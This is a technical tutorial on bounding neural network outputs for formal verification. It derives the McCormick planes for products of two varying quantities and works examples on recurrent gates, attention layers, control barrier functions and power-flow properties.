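# McCormick envelopes and linear bounds for products of two variables in neural network verification

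## Background: proving bounds on a network's output

Neural network verification means proving that a property of a network's output holds for every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this because the region contains infinitely many inputs. A verifier instead bounds the output by replacing each nonlinear operation in the network with linear functions that stay below and above it, then propagating those functions through to the output. When the operation multiplies two quantities that both vary, as in attention layers and the gates of recurrent networks, the standard replacements are the four planes of the McCormick envelope. Most of the method does not involve products and is easiest to follow on a network without them.

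### The verification problem

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and computes:

- s₁ = 2a + b and s₂ = −3a + 4b
- h₁ = ReLU(s₁) and h₂ = ReLU(s₂)
- t₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂ and t₂ = 2h₁ + h₂
- g₁ = ReLU(t₁) and g₂ = ReLU(t₂)
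- m = −2g₁ + g₂

Here ReLU(s) = max(0, s). We treat m as the margin of a two-class classifier, the score of the first class minus the score of the second, so the classifier picks the first class when m is positive. At a = 0, b = 1, the margin is 6. If each input can change by up to a perturbation radius ε, the verification problem is to decide whether m stays positive for every a in [−ε, ε] and every b in [1 − ε, 1 + ε].

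An image classifier poses the same problem with thousands of inputs. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, state the property as the correct class scoring higher than every other class for all inputs that differ from a given one by at most ε in each coordinate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an image benchmark from the field's annual contest that uses small radii ε of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, which are one, two and eight steps of an 8-bit pixel value.

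Finding the exact minimum of the margin is NP-complete, so verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. If the lower bound is above zero, the property holds. If it is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be loose.

A bound is sound if no input in the region violates it. An unsound bound can produce a false proof, which is much worse than failing to prove a true property because a bound is loose. The contest's scoring reflects this, with 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for an incorrect one.

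Soundness here usually refers to exact real arithmetic. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, state that the guarantees of their tool, like those of other leading verifiers, hold only up to floating-point rounding. The deployed network can also behave differently from the network on paper. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular order or precision of floating-point operations, and these networks misled every verifier tested. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still compute something else. These limits also apply to the formulas for products.

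### Interval arithmetic

The bounds that take the least computation use only the lower and upper ends of each value's range. The lower end of a sum is the sum of the lower ends, and the upper end is the sum of the upper ends. Multiplying by a negative constant swaps the ends, and ReLU applies to each end separately. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) gives the lower bound for a whole linear layer, which multiplies positive weights by lower ends and negative weights by upper ends.

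Take ε = 2, so that a lies in [−2, 2] and b in [−1, 3]. Then s₁ lies in [−5, 7] and s₂ in [−10, 18]. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [0, 7] and h₂ in [0, 18]. The next layer gives [−36, 28] for t₁ and [0, 32] for t₂, and the margin ends up in [−56, 32]. Its true range is [−33, 18.86]. (The paper prints 18.89 for the upper end, but the maximum is 18 + 6/7, at a = 6/7 and b = 3.)

The value −56 requires both g₁ = 28 and g₂ = 0. The first needs h₁ = 7 and the second needs h₁ = 0, so no input produces both. Interval arithmetic cannot exclude this combination because it does not track how quantities depend on each other. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a minimal example in which a network adds an input from [0, 1] to its own negation. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes the bounds [−1, 1].

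### Linear bounds and back-substitution

A linear bound keeps the dependence. Suppose the input s of a ReLU lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u. The straight line between the two ends of the graph stays above the function:

ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l).

Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns its input s, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0, so both the upper and lower bounds are exact in these cases. Researchers call a neuron unstable when its input interval [l, u] contains both negative and positive values, and only unstable neurons introduce error.

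Back-substitution starts from the output and replaces each intermediate quantity by its linear bound, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. The sign of a coefficient decides which bound goes in. For a lower bound on m, a quantity with a positive coefficient gets its lower line. A quantity with a negative coefficient gets its upper line, since −2g₁ is smallest where g₁ is largest. With ε = 2, the intervals from above and a lower slope of 0, the steps are:

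1. Start from m = −2g₁ + g₂. Since t₂ is never negative, g₂ = t₂. The coefficient of g₁ is negative, so its upper line goes in, g₁ ≤ 0.4375t₁ + 15.75. This gives m ≥ −0.875t₁ + t₂ − 31.5.
2. Write t₁ and t₂ in terms of h₁ and h₂, which is exact: m ≥ −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5.
3. The coefficient of h₁ is negative, so use its upper line, h₁ ≤ (7/12)(s₁ + 5). The coefficient of h₂ is positive, so use its lower line, h₂ ≥ 0. This gives m ≥ −0.875s₁ − 35.875.
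4. Write s₁ in terms of the inputs: m ≥ −1.75a − 0.875b − 35.875.
5. Both coefficients are negative, so the minimum over the region is at a = 2, b = 3, and it equals −42.

The improvement over −56 comes from step 2. The term in t₁ contributes −3.5h₁ and the term in t₂ contributes 2h₁, and we add these to get −1.5h₁ before choosing a worst case for h₁. For an upper bound on m, we reverse the rule and replace a variable with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if its coefficient is negative. The lower line g₁ ≥ 0 gives m ≤ 2h₁ + h₂, and replacing h₁ and h₂ with their upper lines then gives an upper bound of 24.3.

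The result is sound because each step replaces the current expression with one that is nowhere larger on the region, so the last expression still lies below m. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal et al., 2026) states the corresponding property for upper bounds as the invariant of the whole procedure.

Steps 2 and 4 add no error, because a linear layer only multiplies the coefficients by its weights and adds its biases to the constant. The bound stays exact through any number of consecutive linear layers, and all the looseness comes from the nonlinear operations.

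An activation with one input needs both an upper and a lower line, because the sign of its coefficient depends on what comes after it. In the example, the lower bound on m used the upper line of g₁, and the upper bound used the lower line.

Back-substitution replaces a quantity with a single expression, so it can use only one line on each side. The tightest convex region around an unstable ReLU is a triangle with two lower edges, the lines 0 and s, so back-substitution has to drop one of them and loses some accuracy. In return, Kern and colleagues explain, the verifier needs no linear-programming solver, because under mild conditions back-substitution gives the same bound as a solver would on the same upper and lower lines, with much less computation.

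The method has several names. *LinSyn* (2022) lists abstract interpretation in the polyhedral domain and symbolic interval analysis. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) treats it as a kind of symbolic-bound propagation. Many recent papers call it linear bound propagation or LiRPA.

Bound propagation is the core of the strongest tools. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers in the 2026 competition combined it with branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts and bounds each part separately. The splitting seems to matter a lot. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties, while a deliberately simple entry that used bound propagation without splitting proved 544, though the two tools differ in other ways too.

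### Where the intermediate intervals come from

The upper line in step 1 depended on knowing that t₁ lies in [−36, 28]. We got that interval from interval arithmetic, which takes little computation. A more accurate method is to treat t₁ as the output and run back-substitution from there, once for each end of the interval. Every layer then needs its own passes back through all the earlier layers, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

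Luna, a tool built by LeCates and Wu, saves computation by running interval arithmetic first and starting backward passes only where it finds unstable neurons. It also skips the backward pass for the first linear layer, where interval arithmetic is already exact. Narrower intervals leave fewer neurons unstable and bring the lines for the remaining ones closer to the activation function.

The effect is visible in the small classifier once ε drops to 1/4. Now s₁ lies in [0.25, 1.75] and s₂ in [2.25, 5.75], so both first-layer ReLUs are exact. Interval arithmetic puts t₁ in [−10.5, 2.5]. Back-substitution from t₁ finds that t₁ = 14a − 4b, which lies in [−8.5, 0.5]. Lower bounds on the margin then come out as follows:

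| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic throughout | −56 | −2.25 |
| Back-substitution, intermediate intervals from interval arithmetic | −42 | 0.52 |
| Back-substitution, intermediate intervals also from back-substitution | −42 | 3.75 |
| True minimum | −33 | 3.75 |

At ε = 1/4 the property is true. Interval arithmetic fails to prove it, but back-substitution succeeds, and the better interval on t₁ closes the remaining gap between the bound and the true value. At ε = 2 the property is false, so no sound method could prove it, and with lower slopes of 0 the extra passes don't improve the bound.

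### When both quantities vary

The multiplications in the network above, such as 4h₁, were all easy to bound. Weights are fixed after training, so 4h₁ has slope 4 everywhere, and the 4 can be used directly in the coefficients of the bounds.

The product xy of two computed quantities, by contrast, has no fixed coefficient to pass back, because its slope in x is y, which itself changes across the region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats multiplication as a nonlinear operation, like ReLU and sine. Bounding the product requires one linear function of x and y that lies below it across the region and another that lies above it. The graph of each function is a plane.

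The two quantities being multiplied, x and y, are called the factors. Their intermediate intervals, x_L ≤ x ≤ x_U and y_L ≤ y ≤ y_U, form a rectangle called the box. The planes must be sound everywhere in the box.

The running example is the box with x in [1, 3] and y in [−1, 2]. The width of an interval is its upper end minus its lower end, so the widths here are 2 and 3. Interval arithmetic bounds a product by multiplying each end of one interval by each end of the other and keeping the smallest and largest results. The four products are −1, 2, −3 and 6, so xy lies in [−3, 6]. This range is exact, since xy is −3 at x = 3, y = −1 and 6 at x = 3, y = 2.

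The trouble starts when the network goes on to use x and y again. Let

f = xy − x/2 − 2y.

Interval arithmetic bounds the three terms separately and gives −3 − 1.5 − 4 = −8.5 as the lower bound. The function can't reach this value because the first term equals −3 only at y = −1, while the last equals −4 only at y = 2. Since f is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed, its minimum over the box occurs at a corner. At the corners (1, −1), (1, 2), (3, −1) and (3, 2), f equals 0.5, −2.5, −2.5 and 0.5, so the true minimum is −2.5. A property such as f > −3 therefore holds on the whole box, but the interval bound can't prove it because it is 5.5 below −3.

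## Finding the products in a network and in the property to be proved

The function f = xy − x/2 − 2y contains three multiplications, but only xy needs bounding planes, because the other two multiply a variable by a constant. A large network can contain hundreds of thousands of multiplications of both kinds. Some products appear only in the property to be proved.

### Listing the products

Verifiers store the function they bound as a computation graph. Li and colleagues define this as a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are inputs, constants and operations and whose edges carry each result to the operations that use it. One pass through the graph finds the products:

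1. Break compound operations such as softmax and layer normalization into elementary ones, because they contain divisions.
2. Mark as varying every input that can change within the region. Trained weights are constants, and so are inputs that the region holds fixed.
3. Go through the operations in order and mark each one as varying if anything it uses is varying.
4. At each multiplication, matrix multiplication and division, check the two operands. If both vary, list them as the factors of a product. If only one does, the operation is linear or, for a constant over a varying denominator, a function of one variable.

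Once the intermediate intervals are available, the list can shrink, because a product is always zero if one of its factors is a ReLU whose input interval lies below zero.

Noting the signs of each product's factors helps, because a factor that is never negative narrows the range of the product. The number of products the network adds together also matters, because their errors add up.

If the two factors depend on the same inputs, the box contains combinations that the network never produces, and the planes have to cover those too. For example, when a quantity in [−1, 2] is multiplied by itself, the box contains the point x = −1, y = 2, where the product is −2, but a square is never negative. A square should therefore go on the list as a function of one variable. Most products with common inputs can't be rewritten this way, and their bounds can be looser than necessary.

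### Recurrent gates

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a cell state c and a hidden state h forward. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, verify such networks with linear bounds. In slightly different notation, their equations for step t are:

- i_t = σ(·), f_t = σ(·), o_t = σ(·) and g_t = tanh(·)
- c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t
- h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

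Each dot stands for a different linear function of the current input and h_{t−1}. The sigmoid σ takes values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element.

Every hidden unit therefore has three products per step. The gates i_t, f_t and o_t are positive, while g_t and tanh(c_t) lie between −1 and 1. The cell state can have either sign and has no fixed bound, but if it starts at 0, it stays between −t and t after t steps, because f_t is below 1 and i_t g_t has absolute value below 1.

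One LSTM that Shi and colleagues verify has 7 steps and 32 hidden units, so it has 3 × 7 × 32 = 672 multiplications. If the initial cell state is a constant, 32 of these are linear and 640 products of two variables remain.

The factors are strongly dependent on each other because all four gates depend on the same input and the same h_{t−1}. Ko and colleagues call this coupling cross-nonlinearity. The cell state c_t also feeds two nonlinear operations, the tanh in its own step and a product in the next, so a narrower interval for c_t improves the bounds on both.

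What counts as a factor is partly a choice. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) treats σ(x)tanh(y) and σ(x)y as single functions of the values that enter the gates.

These functions are neither convex nor concave, and the McCormick planes don't apply to them directly. *STR-Cert* (2024) treats networks that read text in images the same way. One can instead take the gate outputs as the factors, which gives a plain product xy, with separate bounds for σ and tanh.

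The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state. In a common version, a reset gate r_t multiplies a linear function of h_{t−1} inside the tanh that produces a candidate state n_t. An update gate u_t then blends the old state with the candidate:

h_t = u_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − u_t) ⊙ n_t.

Rewriting the blend as n_t + u_t ⊙ (h_{t−1} − n_t) reduces the number of products per unit from two to one. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. Because h_t is a weighted average of n_t and h_{t−1}, it stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there.

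### Gated linear units and polynomial layers

A gated linear unit computes two linear functions of the same input, applies an activation to one of them and multiplies the results:

output = act(Vx + b) ⊙ (Wx + c), where x here is the layer's whole input vector.

Each hidden unit has one product, and the next linear layer adds these products with fixed weights. With a sigmoid activation, the gate is always positive. In SwiGLU, the version common in language models, the gate can be slightly negative. The other factor can have either sign.

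Polynomial layers have no activation function, so their only nonlinearity is multiplication. A typical layer multiplies the result so far by a new linear function of the input. Both factors depend on the same input, and neither has a known sign. Stacking these layers produces products of many factors.

### Attention

Attention layers usually contribute the most products. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, describe the computation for a sequence of n positions. Linear functions turn the vector at each position into a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between positions i and j is the sum of the d products of matching query and key entries:

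S_ij = q_i1 k_j1 + … + q_id k_jd.

A softmax turns each row of scores into positive attention weights A_ij that add up to 1. The output at position i is the weighted sum of the values, A_i1 v_1 + … + A_in v_n, so each of its entries is a sum of n products.

Queries, keys and values can have either sign. The attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but bounding each product separately does not use the constraint on their sum.

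The Transformers in this work have 4 heads and a hidden size of 256. With the usual split of 64 entries per head, each head needs 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 multiplications to compute the scores for a 32-word sentence and another 65,536 to compute its outputs. The four heads together need 524,288 multiplications in each layer.

Not all of these products have two varying factors. If only one word can change, 961 of the 1,024 scores per head in the first layer are constants and 62 are linear. Only the changed word's score with itself has two varying factors in each term, and both depend on that word. Each output sum also has only one term in which both factors vary, the term containing the changed word's value. From the second layer on, every position varies, so the full count applies.

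### Division and normalization

Dividing x by a positive y is the same as multiplying x by 1/y. The Transformer verifier of Shi and colleagues uses this to bound a quotient in two steps, first bounding the one-variable function 1/y and then the product of x and 1/y. The interval for y must exclude zero because otherwise 1/y has no finite bounds.

The softmax contains one such division per attention weight, e^{s_j} divided by the sum of the e^{s_k} in the row. Both factors are positive, and the numerator is one of the terms in the denominator. Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^{s_j} gives 1/Σ_k e^{s_k − s_j}, which contains no product but requires n² exponentials per row instead of n.

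Layer normalization subtracts the mean from each entry of a vector and divides the result by the square root of the variance plus a small constant. This is a product of the centered entry, which can have either sign, and the reciprocal of the square root, which is positive. Both factors depend on the same vector. The reciprocal's interval can become very wide. If the lower bound on the variance is 0 and the constant is 10⁻⁵, the upper end is about 316. Shi and colleagues removed the variance terms from their Transformers, which tightened the bounds and left accuracy about the same.

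### Uncertain weights

Everything so far assumes that the weights are constants. In a Bayesian neural network they are random variables, and a proof may have to cover a range of values for each weight. A linear layer is then no longer linear, because every term in its sums multiplies a varying weight by a varying activation. *BNN-DP* (2023) certifies such networks with interval and linear bounds. An activation depends only on the input and on earlier layers' weights, so if each weight varies independently, the two factors in a term do too. The pair of factors can then reach every corner of its box, provided the interval for each factor is exact.

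### Products of derivatives

Some properties concern the slope of a network, and computing a slope multiplies the derivatives of successive layers. The smallest example is B(z) = w₃ tanh(w₂ tanh(w₁z)). By the chain rule, its derivative is

w₁w₂w₃ · tanh′(s₂) · tanh′(s₁), with s₁ = w₁z and s₂ = w₂ tanh(s₁).

The weights are constants, but the two tanh derivatives depend on z, and each is positive and at most 1. In a wider network, the derivative of each layer is a matrix, and each entry of the product of two such matrices is a sum of products, one for each unit in the layer between them. None of these products appear in the forward pass, so Li and colleagues add nodes for the derivatives to the computation graph, and the same search then finds the products.

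Control barrier functions need these derivatives. Suppose a system's state z changes at the rate F(z) + G(z)a, where a is a control that an operator or controller can choose within limits. A barrier function B is negative at every unsafe state, and wherever B(z) ≥ 0 it satisfies

∇B(z)·F(z) + max_a ∇B(z)·G(z)a + γB(z) ≥ 0

for a constant γ > 0. If both conditions hold, some choice of controls keeps the system safe forever, provided it starts where B(z) ≥ 0. The products here are between entries of the gradient ∇B and entries of F and G. The control adds no further varying factor, because the expression is linear in a and its maximum lies at a corner of the allowed range.

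Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, bound this condition when B is a neural network. Their method works as follows:

1. Start from the derivative of the output layer, which is a constant matrix because that layer has no activation.
2. Move back one layer and write linear bounds for the derivatives collected so far and for the new layer's derivative, both in terms of the same layer's values.
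3. For each product of two entries, blend the two lower McCormick planes into one. Then replace each factor by its lower or upper linear bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The upper side works the same way.
4. Repeat back to the first layer, which gives linear bounds on ∇B in terms of the state.
5. Bound F and G by first-order Taylor expansions with a guaranteed error term, and use the McCormick planes again for the products with ∇B.

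If the result is inconclusive on a region, the method splits the region in two along its longest edge and tries again.

The experiments cover six systems with tanh networks, and every blend gives the two planes equal weight. The method proved the conditions on the whole state space in all six cases, using a desktop computer with a 6 GB graphics card. The comparison is with dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, on the same networks:

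| Hidden layers | Time | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Where both methods finished, the new one was more than 300 times faster. Some of that speedup probably comes from running many regions at once on the graphics card. The region counts also suggest that the method relied heavily on splitting, so the results better support using the planes on small regions than on large ones. The systems were also small, with at most four state variables.

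### Properties that contain products

One way to prove that a system settles at a resting point is to find an energy-like function V that satisfies the Lyapunov conditions, which require V to decrease over time. In continuous time, Li and colleagues require ∇V(z)·F(z) ≤ −κV(z) for some κ > 0, where F now includes the controller. With n state variables, the left side is a sum of n products, each multiplying a partial derivative of V by the rate of change of the corresponding variable. The discrete-time version compares V at the next state with V at the current one, so it adds no products beyond those already in V and the system.

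A contraction condition, which proves that nearby trajectories approach each other, contains more products. It includes the expression ΔᵀMΔ, where Δ is the difference between two next states and M is a matrix that depends on the state. For a state with n entries, this expands to a sum of n² terms, each with three varying factors, one entry of M and two entries of Δ. In the diagonal terms, the two entries of Δ are the same, so the term contains a square.

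AC optimal power flow is the problem of choosing power plants' output to meet demand at the lowest cost within the grid's physical limits. In the ML4ACOPF benchmark, as described by Shi and colleagues in their 2024 paper on branch and bound, a network takes power demands as inputs and returns an operating plan. The property to be proved is that the plan satisfies constraints such as limits on generation and the balance of power. The computation graph includes the calculation of constraint violations and contains sines, squares and products as well as the network's activations.

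The textbook equation for power flow explains where such products come from. The active power that enters the grid at bus i, a connection point, is

P_i = Σ_j V_i V_j (g_ij cos(θ_i − θ_j) + b_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)).

Here V is a voltage magnitude, which is positive, θ is a phase angle, and g_ij and b_ij are constants of the grid. The sum runs over the buses connected to bus i. Each term with j ≠ i has three varying factors: the two voltages and the bracket. The term with j = i is a constant times a squared voltage.

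These equations can also be handled without linear planes. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) puts the quadratic terms and the ReLUs into a single semidefinite relaxation, a convex bound that is tighter but takes more computation. It reports much better bounds than those from the commercial solver Gurobi. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) verifies all operational constraints for trained networks on grids of up to 793 buses.

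Benchmarks can also put such constraints outside the network file. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for stating properties, handles nonlinear operations. A complete list of the products therefore includes any in the property file.

The table lists each kind with its factors. "Either" means that a factor can be positive or negative.

| Kind | Factors | Signs | Products per sum | Common inputs |
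|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM cell state | f_t and c_{t−1}; i_t and g_t | gates positive, others either | 2 | yes |
| LSTM hidden state | o_t and tanh(c_t) | positive, either | 1 | yes |
| GRU reset | r_t and a linear function of h_{t−1} | positive, either | 1 | yes |
| GRU update, rewritten | u_t and h_{t−1} − n_t | positive, either | 1 | yes |
| Gated linear unit | gate and linear function | gate positive for a sigmoid, either for SwiGLU; other either | 1, then the hidden width in the next layer | yes |
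| Polynomial layer | result so far and linear function | either | 1 per multiplication | yes |
| Attention scores | query and key entries | either | d | usually |
| Attention output | attention weight and value entry | positive, either | n positions | usually |
| Softmax division | exponential and reciprocal of the sum | both positive | 1 | yes |
| Layer normalization | centred entry and reciprocal of the spread | either, positive | 1 | yes |
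| Uncertain weights | weight and activation | depends on their intervals | layer width | no, if weights vary independently |
| Derivatives of layers | derivatives collected so far and next layer's derivative | either; sign of the fixed weight for tanh | layer width | yes |
| Barrier and Lyapunov conditions | gradient entry and rate of change | either | number of state variables | usually |
| Contraction condition | two entries of Δ and one of M | either | n² for n state variables | yes |
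| Power flow | two voltages and a trigonometric term | voltages positive, other either | number of connected buses | usually |

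## Writing the four planes for one product

Each two-factor product in the table needs planes that are sound on its box. The four standard planes follow from the fact that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative.

### Deriving the planes

Inside the box, x − x_L and y − y_L are both at least zero, so their product is too:

(x − x_L)(y − y_L) = xy − y_L x − x_L y + x_L y_L ≥ 0.

Moving everything except xy to the other side gives the first lower plane:

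xy ≥ L1 = y_L x + x_L y − x_L y_L.

The ends x_L and y_L are fixed numbers, so L1 is linear in x and y. The distances to the upper ends, x_U − x and y_U − y, are also non-negative, and multiplying them gives the second lower plane, L2.

For an upper plane, we multiply the distance to a lower end by the distance to an upper end, because xy then appears with a minus sign:

(x − x_L)(y_U − y) = −xy + y_U x + x_L y − x_L y_U ≥ 0.

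This gives U1, and the remaining pair of distances gives U2.

| Plane | Formula | Gap to xy | Exact along | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | y_L x + x_L y − x_L y_L | (x − x_L)(y − y_L) | x = x_L and y = y_L | −x + y + 1 |
| L2 | y_U x + x_U y − x_U y_U | (x_U − x)(y_U − y) | x = x_U and y = y_U | 2x + 3y − 6 |
| U1 | y_U x + x_L y − x_L y_U | (x − x_L)(y_U − y) | x = x_L and y = y_U | 2x + y − 2 |
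| U2 | y_L x + x_U y − x_U y_L | (x_U − x)(y − y_L) | x = x_U and y = y_L | −x + 3y + 3 |

Each entry in the gap column is the product of two distances that we started from. It is zero wherever either distance is zero, so each plane is exact along two edges of the box that meet at a corner.

For the box with x in [1, 3] and y in [−1, 2], the planes take these values:

| Point (x, y) | xy | L1 | L2 | U1 | U2 |
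|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| (3, −1) | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Centre (2, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each plane equals xy at three corners and differs from it at the fourth by w_x w_y, which is 6 here. A single plane can therefore be worse than interval arithmetic in part of the box. For example, L2 falls to −7 at (1, −1), although xy is never below −3 in the box. L1 is exact at that corner, so the higher of the two lower planes is still a good bound there.

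The two lower planes are equal along the diagonal from (1, 2) to (3, −1). L1 is higher on the side that contains (1, −1), and L2 is higher on the other side. The two upper planes are equal along the other diagonal, from (1, −1) to (3, 2).

### The four-corner test

A plane P(x, y) = ax + by + c is a sound lower bound on xy over the whole box if and only if P ≤ xy at the four corners, and a sound upper bound if and only if P ≥ xy there. For fixed y, the difference P − xy is linear in x, so its maximum along a horizontal line is reached on the left or right edge of the box. On those edges x is fixed and the difference is linear in y, so its maximum over the box is reached at a corner. By the same argument, its minimum is also reached at a corner.

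The test applies to any plane. For example, the tangent plane to the surface at the centre of the running box is 0.5x + 2y − 1. At the four corners, in the order of the table, this plane minus xy equals −1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so it is neither a lower bound nor an upper bound. Lowering it by 1.5 makes it a sound lower bound, and raising it by 1.5 makes it a sound upper bound. For any slopes a and b, the best constant for a lower bound is the smallest value of xy − ax − by at the corners.

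The test is also a quick way to check code, but it should cover boxes whose bounds have different combinations of signs. Suppose a programmer writes L1 with the wrong sign on its constant, as y_L x + x_L y + x_L y_L. On the running box this gives −x + y − 1, which lies 2 below the correct plane and is still sound because x_L y_L is negative. On the box [1, 3] × [1, 2] the same code gives x + y + 1, which equals 3 at the corner (1, 1), where the product is 1. A stricter test, which catches the mistake on both boxes, is to check that the plane equals xy at exactly three corners and differs from it by w_x w_y at the fourth.

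### Why no convex region is tighter

A region is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and the convex hull of a set is the smallest convex region containing it. The McCormick envelope is the set of points (x, y, z) with z at or above both lower planes and at or below both upper planes. It is the convex hull of the product's graph and is a tetrahedron whose four corners are the points of the graph above the corners of the box.

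The envelope contains the graph because the planes are sound, and it is convex because four linear inequalities define it. We still need to show that every point of the envelope is a weighted average of the four corner points. Any convex region that contains the graph contains these corners, so it must then contain the whole envelope.

Take a point (x, y, z) in the envelope and assume that both widths are positive. Give each corner a weight based on the distance between z and the one plane that misses that corner:

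- (x_U, y_U) gets (z − L1)/(w_x w_y)
- (x_L, y_L) gets (z − L2)/(w_x w_y)
- (x_U, y_L) gets (U1 − z)/(w_x w_y)
- (x_L, y_U) gets (U2 − z)/(w_x w_y)

All four weights are non-negative, because the point satisfies the four inequalities. The rest is a matter of checking that they add up to 1 and average to the right point:

1. Subtracting the formulas gives U1 − L1 = w_y(x − x_L) and U2 − L2 = w_y(x_U − x). These add up to w_x w_y, so the weights add up to 1.
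2. The two corners with x = x_U have a total weight of (U1 − L1)/(w_x w_y) = (x − x_L)/w_x. The average of the corners' first coordinates is therefore x_L + (x − x_L) = x.
3. The two corners with y = y_U have a total weight of (U2 − L1)/(w_x w_y) = (y − y_L)/w_y, so the second coordinates average to y.
4. L1 is linear, so its value at (x, y) is the weighted average of its values at the corners. Those values equal the corner products, except at (x_U, y_U), where L1 is too low by w_x w_y. The corner products therefore average to L1 + (z − L1) = z.

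For example, the point (2, 0.5, 0) lies inside the running example's envelope. Its weights are 1/12 at (3, 2), 1/12 at (1, −1), 5/12 at (3, −1) and 5/12 at (1, 2). With these weights, the corner products 6, −1, −3 and 2 average to 0, the point's third coordinate.

Linderoth (2004), in *A Simplicial Branch-and-Bound Algorithm for Solving Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs*, gives a second description of the envelope using these weights and attributes it to Sherali and Alameddine. The envelope's lower surface at (x, y) is the smallest weighted average of the corner products over all weights for which the weighted average of the corners is (x, y), and its upper surface is the largest such average.

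Because the envelope is the convex hull of the graph, a linear function of x, y and z has the same minimum on both, and it reaches that minimum at one of the four corner points. The function f = xy − x/2 − 2y is linear in x, y and the product, so minimizing it over the envelope gives its true minimum, −2.5. This proves f > −3, which interval arithmetic could not prove. Back-substitution can lose some of this accuracy because it keeps only one lower and one upper plane.

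The result also covers only one product at a time. When several products share factors, other convex relaxations can be tighter than a separate envelope for each product. In *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that chooses which relaxation to apply to each term of a problem. On 241 quadratic test problems, it improved the lower bounds from McCormick envelopes by 13.52%.

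### The largest gap

The gap below xy is the smaller of the gaps of L1 and L2. To find its maximum, measure each factor's position in its interval as a fraction, s = (x − x_L)/w_x and t = (y − y_L)/w_y. The gap is then

w_x w_y · min(st, (1 − s)(1 − t)).

The smaller of two non-negative numbers is at most the square root of their product, which here is √(s(1 − s) · t(1 − t)). Both s(1 − s) and t(1 − t) are at most 1/4, and they both reach 1/4 only at s = t = 1/2. The largest gap is therefore w_x w_y/4, at the centre of the box. The gap on the upper side is w_x w_y · min(s(1 − t), (1 − s)t), and by the same argument it has the same maximum at the same point.

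In the running example, the largest gap is 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, which matches the bounds of −0.5 and 2.5 around the true product of 1 at the centre. Each radius is half a width, so the largest gap also equals r_x r_y. Averaged over the whole box, the gap on each side is w_x w_y/12, or 0.5 in the example.

The largest gap depends only on the box's widths, not its position. The box [101, 103] × [99, 102] has the same largest gap of 1.5, although the products in it are around 10,000.

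### Where the planes come from

The inequalities come from global optimization, the search for the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. McCormick (1976), in *Computability of global solutions to factorable nonconvex programs*, showed how to replace such a problem with a convex one whose minimum is never higher. If the convex problem's minimum on some region exceeds a value already found elsewhere, the search can skip that region. The method works for factorable functions, which are built from sums, products and functions of one variable, as neural networks mostly are.

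McCormick (1985), in *Global Solutions to Factorable Nonlinear Optimization Problems Using Separable Programming Techniques*, works through an example that contains the product sin(p) · e^(−q/2), with p and q between 0 and 10. The sine lies in [−1, 1] and the exponential in [e⁻⁵, 1]. Multiplying the distances to the lower ends gives

sin(p) · e^(−q/2) ≥ e⁻⁵ sin(p) − e^(−q/2) + e⁻⁵,

which is L1 with the two functions as factors. The distances to the upper ends give L2 in the same way. The next step replaces the sine and the exponential with convex lower bounds of their own. For the full function, which also contains an integral term, the resulting convex problem has its minimum at p = 4.66 and q = 0. The true minimum is at p = 4.71 and q = 0. A neural network verifier follows the same order when it writes planes in terms of the factors and then bounds the factors.

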